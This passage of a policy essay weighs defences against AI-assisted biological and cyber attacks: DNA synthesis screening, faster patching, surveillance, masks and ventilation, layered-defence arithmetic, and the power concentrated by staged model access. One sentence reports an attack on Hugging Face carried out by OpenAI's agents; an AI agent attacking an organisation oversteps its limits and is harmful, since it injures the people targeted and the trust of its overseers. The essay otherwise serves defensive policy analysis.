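Few weak actors have a federal grant, which limits the policy's use against them. It binds university scientists, but a private buyer can still use a supplier that does no screening. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes suppliers will respond by screening all their customers, which would make it harder for skilled individuals to misuse synthetic DNA. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to screen them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds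 that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use, and that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it.

Congress could close the largest gap by requiring gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to impose this requirement. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for a legal requirement. Such a law would cost the AI companies little, because the burden would fall on DNA suppliers.

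American law would still not directly cover foreign suppliers. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis companies, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) examines parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that rules for access to the American market may spread screening abroad through commercial pressure, without a treaty. This pressure would work best on suppliers that want American customers.

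Screening also misses attackers who do not need synthetic DNA. The doctor arrested in Gujarat allegedly worked with a plant toxin, and Bruce Ivins had a flask of anthrax spores at work. But most weak actors have no access to a laboratory's collection, so they are among the people most likely to depend on a mail-order supplier.

### Protecting the target

A patched system or a building with clean air is protected whichever AI model the attacker used. These measures are meant to reduce the harm an attack can do.

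Software companies are trying to patch faster. From January 2027, Anthropic will give developers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic is making the change because it thinks other models will find the same flaws more and more often. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero days, will reach a 30-day deadline in January 2028.

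A shorter deadline may push a developer to write the patch sooner, but attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that it gives them "a complete blueprint". The security researcher Himanshu Anand claims that AI can turn a patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. If he is right, a business that takes two weeks to install updates is exposed for nearly all of that time. Automatic updates would help the trailing-edge firms that Murphy and Stone describe. Giving each employee and program as few permissions as possible would also help, because a single break-in would expose less.

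Disease surveillance works like an intruder alarm. Public health agencies look for unusual illness in hospitals or traces of a pathogen in sewage. This can give them more time to respond, though it cannot prevent the first infections. If each case infects two others, agencies that respond three rounds of infection earlier face an eighth as many new cases. The extra time helps only if hospitals have beds and protective equipment ready, and if manufacturers can produce a vaccine or treatment quickly.

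Masks and air cleaning can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. If a mask halves the virus its wearer breathes out and halves the virus its wearer breathes in, a quarter as much virus would pass between two people wearing masks. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of virus is roughly inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces it, so raising that rate from two room volumes an hour to six would cut the concentration to a third. If each case would otherwise infect two people, measures that prevented 60 per cent of infections would reduce that number to 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink.

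Masks leak in practice, and people standing face to face can infect each other even when the rest of the air is clean. Filters don't stop diseases that spread through food or mosquitoes, and surveillance comes too late for the victims of a nerve agent. Gronvall argues that DNA screening is only one of many tools and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. These would also help in a natural pandemic, which makes the spending easier to justify to people who doubt that an attack will come.

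Britain's 2023 biological security strategy is implicitly based on "deterrence-by-denial", according to a description carried in Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. This is the idea that people are less likely to attempt an attack they expect to fail. This approach might discourage an organised group that has other options, but someone in the apocalyptic residual might try anyway.

### The arithmetic of layers

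Lohn's formula for the layers of a computer network also applies to an attacker who has to get past a model's access controls, a DNA supplier and a protected population. For illustration, suppose that each of these three layers independently stops 90 per cent of attempts. A single attempt then gets through 0.1 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

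1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Layers often share weaknesses, however. A stolen identity belonging to a respected scientist might satisfy both the AI company and the DNA supplier, and an insider at a public health laboratory might know how to defeat the surveillance as well. Suppose that one attempt in 100 exploits a weakness common to all three layers and always succeeds. Each layer still stops 90 per cent of attempts overall, so separate tests of the layers would find nothing wrong. If s is the share of attempts that exploit the common weakness and f is the chance that each layer fails in the other attempts, the chance of success is

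q = s + (1 − s)f³.

If s is 1 per cent, f has to be about 9.1 per cent to keep each layer's overall failure rate at 10 per cent. This makes q about 1.1 per cent, more than ten times the original figure.

| Attempts | At least one success, independent layers | At least one success, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Raising each layer's success rate from 90 to 95 per cent would barely help against the attempts that exploit the shared weakness. A fourth layer that stopped 90 per cent of all attempts, including those, would cut the 66 per cent to about 10. Defences of different kinds are therefore worth more than several versions of the same check. An air filter is useful here because it works without verifying anyone's identity.

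The layers also help only against attackers who have to pass through them. Someone with a capable open-weight model doesn't face the access controls, and a scientist who already has a stored pathogen doesn't need a DNA supplier. If only one layer remained and it stopped 90 per cent of attempts, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

### The objection from concentrated power

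Restricting access gives power to whoever decides who gets it. Anthropic judges who is a legitimate defender, and the US government helps it vet applicants for the highest level of access. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid with the best tools may therefore need approval from both. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red Team access, however skilled they are. The developers keep the unrestricted models, and outsiders have fewer chances to learn what those models can do. A government could use the fear of weak actors to justify keeping advanced AI for itself, and combining such a monopoly with universal surveillance would be especially dangerous.

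Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro that staff at Hugging Face could not use frontier models while responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its Defense level within a few days, which is quick for vetting but too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder.

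Supporters of staged access reply that its restrictions are narrow and temporary. The public can still use the general models to review code and look for flaws in their own software, and Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to a programme open to most security teams. Releasing everything at once would not distribute power evenly either, since a rich organisation can run far more copies of a model than an individual can. OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, which addresses the cost but also makes them more dependent on OpenAI.

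The reply is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Software makers can use a head start to repair flaws, and the case for a restriction weakens once attackers can download an equally capable model, because the restriction then mainly hinders defenders. A company could make a promise to lift the restriction at that point credible by publishing its criteria in advance, setting a date to review them and letting an outside body hear appeals. Nobody can make the human population resistant to biological attack in six months, so a restriction in biology might have to last for years, and the objection grows stronger the longer it lasts.

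DNA screening and clean air raise this problem less, because neither requires anyone to decide who may use AI. Screening gives suppliers and the state some power over biologists, who may wait longer for an order or have to explain their work. But this power is much smaller than control over a general-purpose technology, and it doesn't restrict which models students, doctors and programmers can use.
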